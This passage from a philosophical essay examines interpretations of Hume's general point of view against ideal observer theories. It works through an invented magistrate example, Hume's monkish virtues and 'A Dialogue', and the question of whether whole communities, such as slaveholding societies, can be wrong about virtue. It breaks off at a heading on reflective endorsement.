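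The surrounding sentences mostly support this second reading. Just before, Hume says that every day we meet people whose situation differs from ours, and that they "could never converse with us" if we always kept to our own point of view. He introduces his conclusion about the standard with "therefore", so he seems to think the standard makes conversation possible. Earlier in the paragraph he says that without general preferences and distinctions our talk would hardly be intelligible. People who couldn't yet understand one another's praise and blame would have had trouble reaching a standard by debate.

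Taylor's reading gets more support from Hume's remark that the more we converse with mankind, the more we are "familiarized" to these general preferences. But "familiarized" suggests that the preferences already exist for us to learn. A child picks up the word "generous" by hearing adults use it, and the adults have the word because they need to talk about people. Neither fact implies that anyone ever argued about what the word should mean. Conversation may create the need for a standard and teach it to newcomers without determining its content.

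Hume had also printed nearly the same sentence in the *Treatise*. If it shows that people construct the standard by talking, then Hume already held that view in the book that Taylor contrasts with the *Enquiry*. What the *Enquiry* says about reasoning supports her reading better, as does the absence of the circle from its account of the common point of view.

### Judges who pool what they know

Ben-Moshe accepts the objections to the circle but keeps it. He proposes a two-stage reconstruction, modeled partly on the critics' joint verdict in Hume's essay on taste. He thinks Hume's later work makes this reconstruction possible, although Hume never set it out.

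Ben-Moshe observes that a person has more than one circle. A merchant has customers and apprentices, but also a family and friends, and a ruler's circles include the whole country. Hume says that we consider a man "with all his relations in society". Ben-Moshe concludes that the full standard of virtue depends on how someone's traits affect the people in all these circles, which is more than any single judge is likely to know.

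In the first stage, each judge does what she can to sympathize with at least some of the people in at least some of the circles, learn how the merchant affects them, and gain some control over her own reactions. In the second stage, the judges talk to one another, and the first stage should have calmed them enough for this to help. A customer's friend and an apprentice's aunt can each supply facts that the other lacks, and they can compare their feelings. If the aunt finds that she is far angrier than other people who know the same facts, she has some reason to think that her closeness to the boy explains it, and she can make allowances.

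They aim for full and unbiased knowledge of how the merchant affects everyone in his circles. This goal helps answer Ben-Moshe's two questions about the constructivist account. Anyone who has sympathized with some of the people concerned may take part, so morality doesn't need rare experts as art does. The judges would also know what it means to finish, which is to have all the relevant information and no bias left. Ben-Moshe calls the result a modest ideal observer theory. People can work out its ideal from the defects they notice in their own judgments.

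Abramson had raised a simpler repair, imagining the merchant among ideal acquaintances, but noted that Hume wouldn't endorse it. Ben-Moshe agrees. Hume wants to know how a person affects the people actually around him, and those people aren't ideal.

The two-stage account deals well with hidden vices. What the merchant does to his apprentices counts against him even if nobody else has found out, because the judges needed complete information and didn't have it. But complete information may not be enough to make them agree. Ben-Moshe says they would agree if their sympathy were also unbiased. Even then, Hume's mild man and his bold man could still differ in temperament. After learning everything about the merchant, the mild man might find his cruelty unforgivable, while the bold man might still give more weight to his enterprise.

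The goal also needs to be stated more carefully. To allow for the virtuous prisoner in the dungeon, Ben-Moshe keeps Hume's rule of considering a trait's usual effects rather than its actual ones. So "full knowledge" should mean knowledge of what traits like the merchant's ordinarily do to people in the position of his customers and apprentices. This leaves the judges much less to find out, though they still have to learn which traits he has.

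### Agreement from the start

Chamberlain holds that habit makes moral feelings uniform from the start. On this reading, how strongly we approve of a trait depends only on how much happiness we associate with traits of that kind. If this is right, other interpreters have been trying to solve a problem that Hume can't have had if he was consistent.

He therefore has to explain why nearness, which strengthens so many other feelings in Hume, has no effect on this one. He finds the explanation in Hume's remarks on vague ideas. The people of Athens once rejected a proposal about which they knew only that it would benefit them greatly and that it was unjust. Hume thinks their general notion of the benefit tempted them less violently than a detailed picture would have. In the same way, Chamberlain argues, if we think of someone's generosity simply as a case of generosity, we have no details to excite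 us, and we feel the same calm approval as anyone else. But if we think of how she sat up with us when we were ill, we feel love, which varies with our situation.

We can have both kinds of feeling at once. Hume observes that a building that looks clumsy and tottering displeases us even when we know it is solid. The displeasure is a kind of fear, but it feels quite different from the fear of standing under a wall that we believe will fall. A man who hopes that a tottering wall will collapse can still find it ugly, and a man who hates his enemy can still calmly approve of the enemy's kindness.

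On this reading of the *Enquiry*, people who take up the common point of view only have to keep their violent feelings out of what they say. This may take what Hume calls strength of mind, the ability to let calm passions prevail over violent ones, but they don't have to imagine living near Brutus. They don't have to consult an ideal observer either, because everyone's calm feelings already agree. People developed a language for expressing these feelings because they found it useful, but they didn't have to agree on the feelings themselves. Chamberlain accepts Taylor's point that Hume pays more attention to language and conversation in the *Enquiry*, but denies that he gives a better account there of how people come to share a standard.

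Two of Hume's sentences are awkward for this reading. When he compares a statesman at home with one abroad, he says that "judgment" corrects our feelings, which sounds like reasoning rather than a calm passion. In a note to the same passage, he says that we correct our "lively sentiments of love and approbation", although approbation is the feeling that isn't supposed to vary. Chamberlain calls both claims misleading. He has a good defence against the first, because Hume says in the next section that people credit reason with decisions that really come from calm passions, by "a natural abuse of terms". His defence against the second is weaker, because he thinks the word "lively" limits Hume's point to violent passions, and that would mean Hume has named approbation as one of them.

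Chamberlain accepts that people disagree about one another's characters, but he thinks much of this disagreement is about how to classify what they see. In his example, a man refuses to spend money on social activities with his colleagues. One colleague thinks he is prudent and approves. Another points out that he shows very little interest in other people, and the first comes to see him as selfish. Once they agree on the word, the feeling follows automatically. People can also change their minds about a whole class of actions. Someone who believes that luxury ruins nations will approve of a politician who taxes it heavily, but will disapprove of the same politician after coming to believe that luxury improves a society.

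This describes many moral arguments fairly well, and it makes the merchant's case easier to handle. Patience and cruelty are separate traits, so everyone can approve of the first and disapprove of the second without deciding which group is really the merchant's circle. But the two villagers associated the same trait with different effects, and Hume says that uncultivated nations value courage above justice because they haven't yet fully experienced the advantages of justice.

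Classification can also depend on feeling. Xiao Qi argued in Hume Studies in 2025 that many of the qualities Hume counts as virtues aren't characterized by motives. The colleague's case depends on a motive, so the people discussing him can make progress by asking what he cares about. Asking that won't settle whether a man is witty or merely tiresome, because the answer depends on whether people enjoy his jokes. If only some of them do, they will disagree about whether to call him witty because they already feel differently about him.

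### Whether Hume had a determinate view

All of these interpreters can quote Hume in their favour. Richard Joyce, in *Expressivism, motivation internalism, and Hume*, says that carefully selected quotations can present Hume as an expressivist, who thinks moral judgments express attitudes and don't state facts. They can also present him as a subjectivist, a moral sceptic, a dispositional theorist, an ideal observer theorist or even a utilitarian. Joyce considers it entirely possible that Hume's position is indeterminate in these modern terms, and equally possible that Hume was "hopelessly confused".

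The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this some support. It describes four main interpretations of what a moral judgment is for Hume, and finds significant textual evidence for each. The judgment may be a feeling, or express one, without stating a fact. It may describe what a spectator feels or would feel. It may be a claim that a trait tends to cause approval in a suitable spectator. Or Hume may have had two things in mind, a feeling and a separate belief. Chamberlain holds a version of the first view and Cohon a version of the last, so they disagree both about the general point of view and about whether "Brutus was virtuous" can be true.

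Joyce's doubt is more convincing about some questions than about others. "Ideal observer" is a twentieth-century label, and it would be surprising if Hume had clearly answered a question that nobody had put to him in those terms. But he did ask whose interests a judge should consider and whether luck should count, and his answers are fairly definite. "Convention" is his own word, so interpreters who call the general point of view a convention can't explain his silence by saying he lacked the word. Joyce also doesn't treat all readings as equally good. He doubts that Hume was straightforwardly an expressivist, and here he disagrees with Chamberlain.

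Bohlin (2014), in *Effects on the Mind as Objects of Reasoning*, also thinks that Hume seems to vacillate, but argues that one of his problems has an answer anyway, namely whether people can settle a moral disagreement by argument. Leaving aside some extreme views, the answer doesn't depend on solving the separate problem of whether moral qualities are facts. According to Bohlin, people can settle a disagreement by argument if they share a perspective, meaning a set of assumptions and the dispositions to feel that go with them. Two people with a normal capacity for sympathy can argue about the merchant, and good evidence about his apprentices may bring them to the same view, but it won't move someone who doesn't care what happens to apprentices.

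Bohlin finds a hint of this in a note to Hume's essay "The Sceptic", where Hume says that even if virtue and vice lie in the mind, as colours do, we can still reason about them because there is "sufficient uniformity in the senses and feelings of mankind". Bohlin admits that he uses concepts Hume didn't have, so his version can't be exactly what Hume thought. But like Hume's confidence in moral argument, it depends on a factual belief about how alike people are. Even Sayre-McCord, who relies on that belief when he appeals to humanity, mentions Hume's tendency to see human nature as "extraordinarily and conveniently uniform".

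## Whether a standard nobody can fully apply can settle disagreements

Suppose people are as alike as Hume thought, so that any two would feel the same about a character if they knew the same things about it. They could still disagree if their standard depended on facts that neither could find out. Sayre-McCord thinks an ideal observer is the wrong standard for people because it would leave them in this position.

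### Why people would guess her verdict differently

The passage that Kawall quotes from Sayre-McCord's 1994 paper contains two claims. The first is that people can't take up the ideal observer's position, because they have "neither the psychological equipment nor the knowledge required". A villager can't feel equally for everybody alive, and she can't work out what her neighbour's temper will have caused fifty years from now. The second claim, on which Sayre-McCord puts more weight, is that people "cannot begin to anticipate" what the observer would feel. If they could, it would hardly matter that they can't take up the observer's position. A patient who can't read an X-ray can still be fairly sure that the surgeon will object to his walking on a broken leg.

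The ideal observer responds to everything a character actually leads to, so anyone who wants to guess her response first has to guess those effects. Two people who disagree about the effects will therefore disagree about her response in the same way, and appealing to her gives them no new way to settle the disagreement.

The general point of view is meant to be easier to reach. Sayre-McCord notes that by a "point of view" Hume mostly means a way of thinking about something, not a place to look at it from. So a judge can presumably adopt one just by deciding what to attend to.

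Kawall rightly points out that Sayre-McCord presents this as reasoning that shaped Hume's theory, not as his own objection to ideal observers, though Sayre-McCord adds that he thinks Hume is "on reasonably solid ground". Other philosophers raise similar doubts themselves. Kawall quotes the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who thinks anyone can be impartial if they try, but that it is much harder to imagine being omniscient, and harder still to imagine how one would then react. Ben-Moshe complains that Firth detached his observer so far from human sensibilities that it is unclear how we could know her reactions, or why they should move us if we did.

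### Kawall's replies

Kawall thinks these critics have mistaken the theory's purpose. They assume that an ideal observer theorist wants people to imagine being the observer whenever they face a moral question. That would make the theory a decision procedure, a method for reaching verdicts, but it only supplies a standard for what makes a verdict correct. Similarly, a bridge is safe if it will stand up under the traffic, but an engineer decides whether to approve the design by following rules about loads and materials. Kawall quotes the philosopher Cynthia Stark, who observes that Firth nowhere recommends that people try to emulate his observer when reasoning about particular situations.

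The ideal observer theorist can therefore use her critics' methods. Marilyn Friedman, one of these critics, recommends talking to other people, because they may notice a prejudice against the old or the disabled that the person who has it cannot see. Kawall sees no reason to disagree, because if conversation exposes bias and uncovers facts, it brings people's verdicts closer to the ideal observer's.

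He also denies that predicting someone's reactions requires sharing her perspective. People can learn how bats will react to things without being able to echolocate. He thinks the prediction is easy in ordinary moral cases. Everybody can tell that an ideal observer would disapprove of torture and can say why, and the reason is much the same as their own.

A critic might worry that an omniscient being would consider facts that would never occur to us, such as the weather on a distant planet. Kawall answers with the example of Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless. She knew a great deal about poverty, and nothing suggests that she considered the movements of comets when deciding what to do about it. If a good and well-informed person ignores such facts, a critic who thinks that more information would make them relevant ought to explain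 why.

This is convincing about comets but less so about long-term consequences, because those are relevant. If shelters like Day's had somehow made homelessness worse over fifty years, a kind person would want to know. Kawall treats unforeseen consequences and hidden motives separately, and he grants that where they are decisive, we may be unable to know how the observer would react. But he thinks such cases are not typical, and that our ignorance in them is a human limitation, not a fault in the theory. Every plausible moral theory has hard cases. Utilitarians struggle to estimate consequences in complex situations, and followers of Kant struggle to work out which principles everyone could act on.

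Someone could still ask how we can be certain we have guessed the observer's reaction correctly. Kawall replies that most philosophers who study knowledge no longer think it requires certainty. Most have also given up the principle that to know something, a person must know that she knows it, since she would then have to know that she knew that, and so on without end. Kawall thinks it is enough for people's judgments about the observer to be reliable.

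He also doesn't think the theory is unfair to people who get a hard case wrong. Given what someone could reasonably have found out, her action can be justified even if it isn't right. An ideal observer would know how little information she had, and needn't blame her.

### Reliable judges who still disagree

These replies make a good case that an ideal observer theory allows people to have moral knowledge. But Sayre-McCord was asking whether the theory would give people a standard they could coordinate around, and a group can know a lot without agreeing much.

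How accurate people are individually does not determine how often they agree. Suppose twelve people are each asked whether the observer would approve of various characters, and each is right nine times in ten, which is reliable by most standards. If their mistakes are independent, all twelve will agree in only about 28 per cent of cases (0.9 to the twelfth power). Suppose instead that four cases in five are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and that in the rest each person effectively tosses a coin. Each is still right nine times in ten, but all twelve now agree in about 80 per cent of cases.

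For Sayre-McCord's purposes, Kawall's claim that ordinary cases are easy matters more than his claim that we are reliable. If he is right about ordinary cases, people who tried to follow the observer would agree most of the time. His distinction between right and justified actions doesn't help with the remaining cases. Two villagers who disagree about the strict schoolmaster may both have thought carefully and deserve no blame for their opinions, but they still have to decide whether to keep him.

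The distinction between a standard and a decision procedure is more promising. An ideal observer theorist could hold that the observer's response determines whether people's judgments are correct, but recommend that everyone judge from the general point of view because it is the best method human beings have. People would then agree because they share a method, and they wouldn't need access to the standard.

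Sayre-McCord raises a problem for Adam Smith that seems to apply here too. Suppose one spectator sets the standard for our moral judgments, and a second sets the standard for judging whether the first is a good one to use. If the second is qualified to do that, why don't we judge people by her reactions directly? He compares this with a familiar difficulty for utilitarians who judge rules by their consequences but insist on judging actions only by the rules. A villager who believes that the ideal observer is the final authority can always reopen the argument by saying that the schoolmaster counts as good by the usual method but isn't really a good man.

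In the law, people accept that a jury's verdict settles what happens to the defendant, though nobody thinks it makes him guilty. The theorist might appeal to this practice, but courts have a rule about when a case is closed and officers to enforce it. Praise and blame have neither, so a villager who thinks the shared method has gone wrong can keep saying so.

Kawall also argues that the general point of view is no better off than the ideal observer's. He jokes that it may be more accessible only in the way that running at 100 kilometres an hour is more accessible to us than running at 150. If two people try to take up the general point of view and only one succeeds, each will think he is the one who did, and they will go on disagreeing. If judges rely on what people generally know, a man who hides his cruelty, as the merchant might, will fool them, and their verdict won't carry much weight.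 If they need to know his real motives, they need more than ordinary people can usually discover.

The joke overstates the point, because ordinary people often do find out what someone is like, especially if they deal with him for years. A judge also needs to know everything about a man's character that the general point of view requires if she is to guess how an ideal observer would respond to him. For that guess she must know his effects on strangers too, although she doesn't have to decide who belongs to his circle. Kawall is right that people can disagree about how to apply any standard. But Sayre-McCord only needs to claim that they would disagree much more about the ideal observer's response. Whether they would depends on how much their guesses vary.

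### The magistrate

In an invented example, three people judge a strict and honest county magistrate. A character like his usually does the people in his circle 6 units of good. A neighbour sympathizes with the circle at nine-tenths of full strength. A carter, who lost 5 units when the magistrate fined him, sympathizes at half strength. A traveller passing through sympathizes at one-tenth.

| | Neighbour | Carter | Traveller |
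| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sympathy with the circle | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 |
| Private interest | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Feeling before any correction | 5.4 | −2 | 0.6 |
| Benefit considered from the general point of view | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Estimated effects on everyone else | −10 | +3 | −4 |
| Estimated effects on everybody | −4 | 9 | 2 |

At first the carter dislikes the magistrate because of the fine, while the other two like him. Without the fine, the carter would feel 3, and all three would approve to different degrees. Distance can distort comparisons between people. If a magistrate in a remote county had a character worth 8, and the neighbour sympathized with that county at one-tenth strength, she would feel only 0.8 for him and 5.4 for her own magistrate. She would prefer the worse man, just as Hume's reader may love his servant more than Brutus.

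From the general point of view, the carter ignores his fine and all three discount their distance from the case. Their feelings may not change much, but they all judge the magistrate's character by the same benefit of 6 and call it good.

Now somebody asks them how an ideal observer would respond to the magistrate's total effects on everyone. The neighbour believes that the thieves he frightens away go and rob the next county, and she puts the harm at 10. The carter thinks that other magistrates have copied his honesty, and adds 3. The traveller has seen vagrants going hungry on the road after the magistrate moved them on, and subtracts 4. Their totals are −4, 9 and 2. The neighbour, who felt warmest toward him, now thinks the observer would condemn him. The carter, the only one who had disliked him, gives him the highest mark. They disagree because they have different beliefs about what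 happens to people they will never meet, not because any of them is being selfish or cold, and they have no good way of checking those beliefs.

If their estimates of the remote effects had all been within 2 units of zero, the totals would have fallen between 4 and 8, and all three would have approved again. Any estimate above −6 leaves the total positive, so only the neighbour's −10 breaks the agreement. Even large remote effects don't prevent agreement when everyone knows their size. If all three knew that the harm to outsiders was exactly 10, they would all reach a total of −4 and condemn him.

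The accessibility argument is stronger when people are more uncertain about a person's remote effects, relative to the good or harm they can see. It is weak against an observer judging a torturer, or a woman who is kind to everyone she meets and has little influence beyond them. It is much stronger where a person's influence is wide and the visible benefit is modest, or where people want to rank characters rather than just approve or disapprove of them. For example, if two magistrates do 6 and 5 units of good for their own circles, an error of 2 units about each can reverse their ranking.

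Sayre-McCord doesn't try to measure this uncertainty. One reason to think it is often small is that someone who knows nothing about a character's remote effects has no more reason to expect harm than good, so she may as well count them as zero. If everybody does the same, they will agree. But people usually have opinions about these effects, such as whether strictness drives crime elsewhere or whether luxury ruins nations, and the opinions conflict.

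The example also favors Sayre-McCord's view, because all three people in it have the same figure for the magistrate's usual effect on his circle. People can disagree about usual effects too, as they did about the killing of tyrants. The general point of view has an advantage only if usual effects on a circle are easier to learn than total effects on everyone. They probably are, because people repeatedly see the same kinds of character at work around them.

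### Whether best guesses might be enough

Sayre-McCord concedes that the ideal observer's inaccessibility "does not automatically settle the issue", because people's best estimates of her response might be enough to resolve their conflicts. He still sides with Hume, because he thinks people's different perceptions of a character's effects are virtually certain to reappear in their estimates of what the observer would perceive.

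In the magistrate's case the disagreements reappear, since each person's estimate of the observer's response is just his own estimate of the effects. But someone who asks what a better-informed judge would think may become more modest about his own opinion. Suppose each of the three decides that the other two are as likely to be right as he is. They would then all adopt the average of their estimates of the remote effects, which is about −3.7. Adding the 6 units of benefit to the circle gives a total of about 2.3, so they all approve.

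This would work only if they trusted one another, and people quarrelling about someone usually don't. A standard that rests on facts nobody can check also makes it easier for a dishonest judge to lie. The carter in the example was scrupulous, but another man with the same grievance could have claimed that the magistrate's remote effects were terrible, and nobody could have proved him wrong. If he had claimed that the magistrate did his own county no good, his neighbours could have pointed to the people who had recovered their stolen goods.

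Even if the three don't average their estimates, the idea of an ideal observer may help them. Before they had a common standard, the carter wanted the magistrate gone and the neighbour wanted him to stay, and neither had any reason to listen to the other. If they both want to know what an ideal observer would think, they can at least look for the same evidence. For example, they might write to the next county and ask about its thieves. Kawall similarly recommends resolving disagreements by making sure that everyone in the dispute has the same relevant information, and by allowing for their prejudices as far as possible.

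This works only if searching for evidence tends to lead people to agree, which depends partly on how much they have to find out. No single judge is likely to apply Ben-Moshe's modest standard fully either, but it concerns only the people in the magistrate's own circles, and somebody has met each of them. The judges can question his family, his clerk and the people he has sentenced, and each answer leaves less to find out. If the standard covers his effects on everyone, an answer from the next county may only raise a question about the county beyond it.

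Ben-Moshe also allows people to use a provisional standard, which they reach by sympathizing with whichever members of the circles they know about. He thinks Hume's description of corrected judgments as "sufficient for discourse" fits this provisional standard. A standard that nobody fully applies can therefore still settle disagreements if people's attempts to apply it converge as they learn more, and if they have a provisional standard to use until then. The general point of view may be such a standard, since it can be hard to learn what someone is really like.

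### An observer who considers only usual effects

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn suggested a different repair in conversation with Sayre-McCord. The ideal observer could respond to the usual consequences of a type of character rather than to all the actual consequences of one person's character. Sayre-McCord calls this a significant departure from standard ideal observer theories.

Estimating the average effects of a type of magistrate, rather than the effects of one individual, would remove much of the uncertainty. Suppose that luck makes the remote effects of individual strict magistrates vary, typically by about 10 units on either side of the average. An estimate of one magistrate's effects is subject to all of that variation. But if a hundred of them have independent luck, their average will typically be within about 1 unit of the true average for the type. So people with enough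 shared experience of strict magistrates could bring their estimates of that average within 2 units of one another, even if they didn't know what effects a particular magistrate had in distant places.

People may disagree about whether strictness itself drives thieves into the next county. That would be part of the usual effect of strictness, so experience of many magistrates would not immediately end the dispute. But people can investigate the question and use what they learn to judge the next strict magistrate.

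Blackburn's observer still has to consider somebody's welfare, and if she considers everyone's, she and Hume will disagree about statesmen. Suppose a certain kind of minister usually does England 6 units of good and France 10 units of harm, and everybody in both countries knows this. People who follow the observer will all count both effects, reach −4 and condemn him, while people who take up Hume's general point of view will all count only the 6 and approve of him. Both standards are accessible here and each produces agreement among the people who use it, so Sayre-McCord's argument from accessibility gives no reason to prefer Hume's. Sayre-McCord would have to appeal instead to the limits of human concern, or to how people in fact judge statesmen.

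If the observer also considers only the circle, her verdicts will mostly match those of an informed judge who takes up the general point of view. The dispute is then mainly about why those verdicts have authority. Sayre-McCord supposes that an ideal observer theorist might adopt Blackburn's change to avoid "unnecessary inaccessibility". A theorist who gives that reason has accepted that a moral standard should be usable, which is what Sayre-McCord most wanted to establish.

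But she could have a different reason. Hume considered usual effects because he thought that bad luck doesn't make a person less virtuous, and he would presumably have thought so even if everyone could easily trace all the consequences of a character. A theorist who leaves luck out because it is no part of anyone's character hasn't conceded anything about accessibility. She can also keep an observer who knows more than the people who consult that observer. If the neighbour, the carter and the traveller all believe that strictness usually does a county 6 units of good, but it actually does harm, the observer will disapprove of the magistrate while the three still agree that he is a good one. Sayre-McCord would have to say whether three people who agree on a false figure have taken up the general point of view.

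## Whether a whole community can be wrong about virtue

On the convention reading, a trait is a virtue if it would win approval from a point of view that people can share. Critics worry that people can just as easily share a prejudice. Suppose everyone in a town admires men who are cruel to foreigners. The townspeople understand one another's praise and agree about who deserves it. They seem to have everything they wanted from a common standard, yet most of us think they are wrong. An ideal observer theorist can easily explain why, since an observer without the town's prejudice would disapprove of these men.

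This worry is most serious for Reed's reading of Hume. *What's Wrong with Monkish Virtues?* argues that consensus settles disputed virtues and that usefulness matters only through its influence on people. If so, the townspeople cannot be wrong once they agree. Sayre-McCord can respond more easily because he separates what people approve of from what is approvable, but he still has to explain how a whole community's approvals could be mistaken.

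Hume himself certainly thought that large communities had been wrong about virtue. Any reading of him has to leave room for that.

### Monks and men of sense

In the Conclusion of the *Enquiry*, Hume lists celibacy, fasting, penance, self-denial, humility, silence and solitude among the "monkish virtues". He says men of sense everywhere reject them because they do nothing for a man's fortune, his company or his own enjoyment. They also "stupify the understanding and harden the heart", and sour the temper. He therefore counts them as vices. Catholic Europe had admired these qualities for more than a thousand years, so he can't have thought that long, widespread agreement was enough to make something a virtue.

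Davie (1999), in *Hume on Monkish Virtues*, argues that Hume's formula doesn't justify his verdict if we follow it "without prejudice". Hume might seem to be simply applying his four sources of merit, since fasting leaves a monk hungry and doesn't feed anyone else, but cases that support Davie are easy to find. A monk who keeps silent lives mostly among other monks, who want quiet for their prayers, so his silence is useful to them and perhaps agreeable to himself. A humble man is usually easier to live with than a vain one, inside or outside a monastery.

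Hume could reply that we should consider how these qualities usually affect people, and that years of solitude usually make a man dull and bad-tempered. This psychological claim could be false. If monks turned out to be mostly cheerful and kind, the men of sense in Edinburgh would be the prejudiced ones, since they had grown up in a Protestant country and seldom met a monk.

His other reply is that monks admire fasting only because of "superstition and false religion". Near the end of "A Dialogue", a short work he printed with the *Enquiry*, he says something similar about the French writer and mathematician Blaise Pascal, who practised severe austerities. Hume compares such artificial lives to experiments in a vacuum, where we can't expect the results we get in ordinary air.

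*Hume's Remarks About "Monkish Virtues"* objects to this kind of defence of Hume, on which his theory is about common morality and common life. If monks fall outside common life, their qualities can't even be vices, because the standard doesn't apply to them. The Trobriand Islanders would presumably fall outside it too, and so would a great many other groups. It is also doubtful whether common life in Catholic Ireland was the same as in Hume's Scotland.

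The convention reading doesn't need to exclude anybody for being unusual. A Scot and a monk can both consider what penance does to the penitent and to the people around him. If they still disagree, it will probably be because the monk thinks penance saves souls. If he were right, penance would be more useful to the penitent than any skill in business, and by Hume's formula it would be a virtue. They disagree about religion, and the Scot can say that Catholic Europe was wrong about penance because it was wrong about what penance achieves. He needs a reason for thinking so other than his neighbours' agreement.

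### The customs of Fourli

Most of Hume's "A Dialogue" concerns differences between whole nations. Palamedes, a traveller, describes a country named Fourli and its most admired citizen, Alcheic, who has married his sister and helped to murder a friend who had once saved his life. When Alcheic falls ill, he hangs himself and dies "universally regretted and applauded". Palamedes then reveals that he has invented only the names. He based Alcheic on the customs and heroes of ancient Greece and Rome, and the murdered friend is Julius Caesar. Palamedes concludes that moral opinions rest mainly on fashion, custom and law.

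The narrator disagrees. The Rhine flows north and the Rhone south, he says, but both rise in the same mountains and gravity moves both. Nations likewise start from the same principles and reach different conclusions because their circumstances and beliefs differ. An Athenian father who left his newborn child to die would have said he did it out of love, because he thought the poverty the child would inherit was worse than death.

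Hume treats only some of these differences as mistakes. He says that customs can change how useful a quality is, and so change its merit. A people constantly at war gets more from courage than a people at peace, so both may be right to rank it as they do. But he also says that people can reason badly in morals, as they can in anything else, and that "sounder reasoning and larger experience" can correct them. This suits the convention reading well, because a community that has misjudged what a trait usually does is wrong by the standard it already uses, and it can discover the mistake.

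Adam Smith was harsher than Hume about the exposure of infants. In a passage that Ben-Moshe quotes, he says that "uninterrupted custom" had so thoroughly authorized it that the Greeks tolerated a barbarous practice. He thought it more pardonable among people too poor to keep both themselves and a child alive. Hume's Athenian father, we may hope, has misjudged how his child's life would go, whereas Smith's Greeks had mostly stopped questioning the practice.

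### How a slaveholding society could find its mistake

A society can also go wrong by agreeing to exclude some people from moral consideration. Ben-Moshe, building on Smith, distinguishes an impartial spectator who applies a society's own standards fairly from one who can judge those standards. A slaveholder may be scrupulously fair between himself and other slaveholders but take "everyone concerned" to mean only people like them. The second spectator counts everyone affected, including the enslaved, so he condemns slavery even where everyone whose opinion counts approves of it.

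Ben-Moshe also describes how a slaveholder might eventually come to see the interests of the people he has enslaved as equal to his own. The slaveholder learns more about them and imagines himself in their situation. His idea of a fair judge then begins to take their interests into account, which makes it easier for him to imagine being one of them, with their outlook instead of his own.

Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English captain of slave ships who later became an abolitionist. In an essay of 1788, Newton answered people who said that Africans had no natural affection and commonly sold their own children. He had lived among Africans and never heard of one instance. He had also slept in African towns in a house full of trade goods, with only a mat for a door, and felt safer than he would have in London. Ben-Moshe grants that Newton's religious conversion may explain part of his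 change of mind, which somewhat weakens the view that religion only distorts moral judgment.

In a note to his essay "Of National Characters", Hume wrote that he suspected black people were naturally inferior to white people. Many of his readers shared that opinion, but their agreement didn't make it true.

A defender of the convention reading can condemn a slaveholding society without appealing to Smith's second spectator, but only if a planter's circle includes everyone he actually deals with, and so the people he enslaves. If the circle includes only the people he could be expected to care about, the neighbours who praised him as a gentle master may have applied their standard correctly, and the objection from shared prejudice succeeds.

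### Chastity and modesty

Hume's treatment of women is a harder case because he defends the custom himself. In the *Treatise* he argues that children need both parents for many years, and that men will accept the trouble and expense only if they believe the children are their own. Because a man can't easily be sure of this, society attaches a special shame to unfaithfulness in women and teaches girls to dislike anything that might lead to it. Hume thinks men have a similar but much weaker duty because less depends on it. In a note on Hume's artificial virtues, Sayre-McCord mentions modesty's "especially strong claim on women" alongside the point that justice does not address the weak.

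A critic who accepts Hume's standard can still find much wrong with this argument. Some men raise children they know are not theirs, so the claim about fathers is at best too strong. The standard also covers a trait's effects on the person who has it, here the wife, so a judge must count her fear and confinement as well as her husband's peace of mind.

Hume unintentionally supplies another criticism. He observes that people demand the same modesty from women too old to have children, although the reason for it no longer applies, and he explains that general rules carry us beyond the cases that gave rise to them. Earlier in the *Treatise* he explains prejudice in almost the same way. People who have decided that no Irishman can be witty, he says, will go on thinking so even while an Irishman is amusing them. General rules also allow us to esteem the virtuous prisoner in the dungeon. So the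 habit of judging by usual effects, which keeps us from judging people by their luck, can also make us judge them by a stereotype. Hume's remedy is to reflect on the rule and correct it with a better one.

But suppose Hume had his facts right, and strict modesty in women usually did more good than harm to the women themselves and the people around them. Judges who took up the general point of view would then approve of it. Someone who still thinks the custom is unjust needs a way to criticize the approval itself.

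### Approving of one's own approvals

On the last pages of the *Treatise*, Hume says that "not only virtue must be approv'd of, but also the sense of virtue", together with the principles that produce this sense. He doesn't elaborate. Sayre-McCord develops the remark into a test that any moral standard has to pass, which philosophers usually call reflective endorsement. In outline:

1. People take up the general point of view and find that they approve of a trait.
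2. From the same point of view, they consider the fact that they approve of it.
3. If they approve of that fact too, the trait merits their approval. If they disapprove, then by their own standard the approval isn't merited, and the standard has failed.

Sayre-McCord thinks that people could fail this test even though they are judging themselves, because of how approval works in Hume. We approve of something by considering its effects on people and feeling pleasure on their account. The habit of approving of a trait also affects people, and its effects may be quite different from those of the trait itself. Suppose that the modesty of individual women is good for their families, but that the general practice of praising it and shaming those who lack it leads some unmarried mothers to hide their pregnancies and kill their babies. A judge could be pleased by the trait but horrified by the practice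 of approving of it.

The test would be much easier to pass on Smith's account, where we approve of feelings because we share them. An impartial spectator who examined his own approvals would always pass, since he would already share them.

This test could go on forever. If people approve of their approval of modesty, someone can ask whether this second approval is merited, and then whether the third is. Sayre-McCord answers that Hume requires only the first step. People don't have to go further, but if they do, an acceptable standard has to pass at every level they examine.

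Sayre-McCord also describes a slightly different test, in which we ask whether it is morally good for us to rely on our approvals as our standard, rather than whether those approvals themselves win approval. He proposes this mainly to rescue Smith, since an impartial spectator who necessarily approves of his own reactions might still disapprove of our using them as a standard. He says Hume could adopt the test too, and that both questions may matter.

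Ben-Moshe thinks that this only pushes the problem back. In his view, an impartial spectator could have no reason to object to our relying on him, and if the spectator judged us by some other standard, we would need to know why that one isn't our moral standard. The first claim seems wrong. The spectator might notice that people who try to consult him usually end up consulting their own wishes, and he might prefer that they follow a few plain rules instead. A Humean judge could find a reason to object even more easily, because she can always look at how relying on the standard affects people.

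Ben-Moshe proposes that each of us ask whether we can recognize the modest ideal observer as the best version of ourselves. He calls this a standard of accessibility, which is close to what Sayre-McCord demanded of the general point of view in 1994. He answers the question of what justifies this further standard by saying that it is meant only to reassure us that we are using a suitable standard, not to make moral judgments correct. He adds that identifying wholeheartedly with an ideal also settles the higher-order questions, and that any higher standard would probably mean nothing to creatures like us.

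Other interpreters give the test an even larger role. Ben-Moshe reports that Baier takes endorsement to be Hume's test for practical reason as well as for morality, and that Korsgaard argues that our moral sense passes it. He also cites Charlotte Brown, who says that, for Hume, our first feelings get their value from the feelings we have about them on reflection. Sayre-McCord, however, thinks that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because it gives a standard no independent support. It shows only that the standard is free of one serious defect, that of being unacceptable by its own measure.

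### When the reflection is biased too

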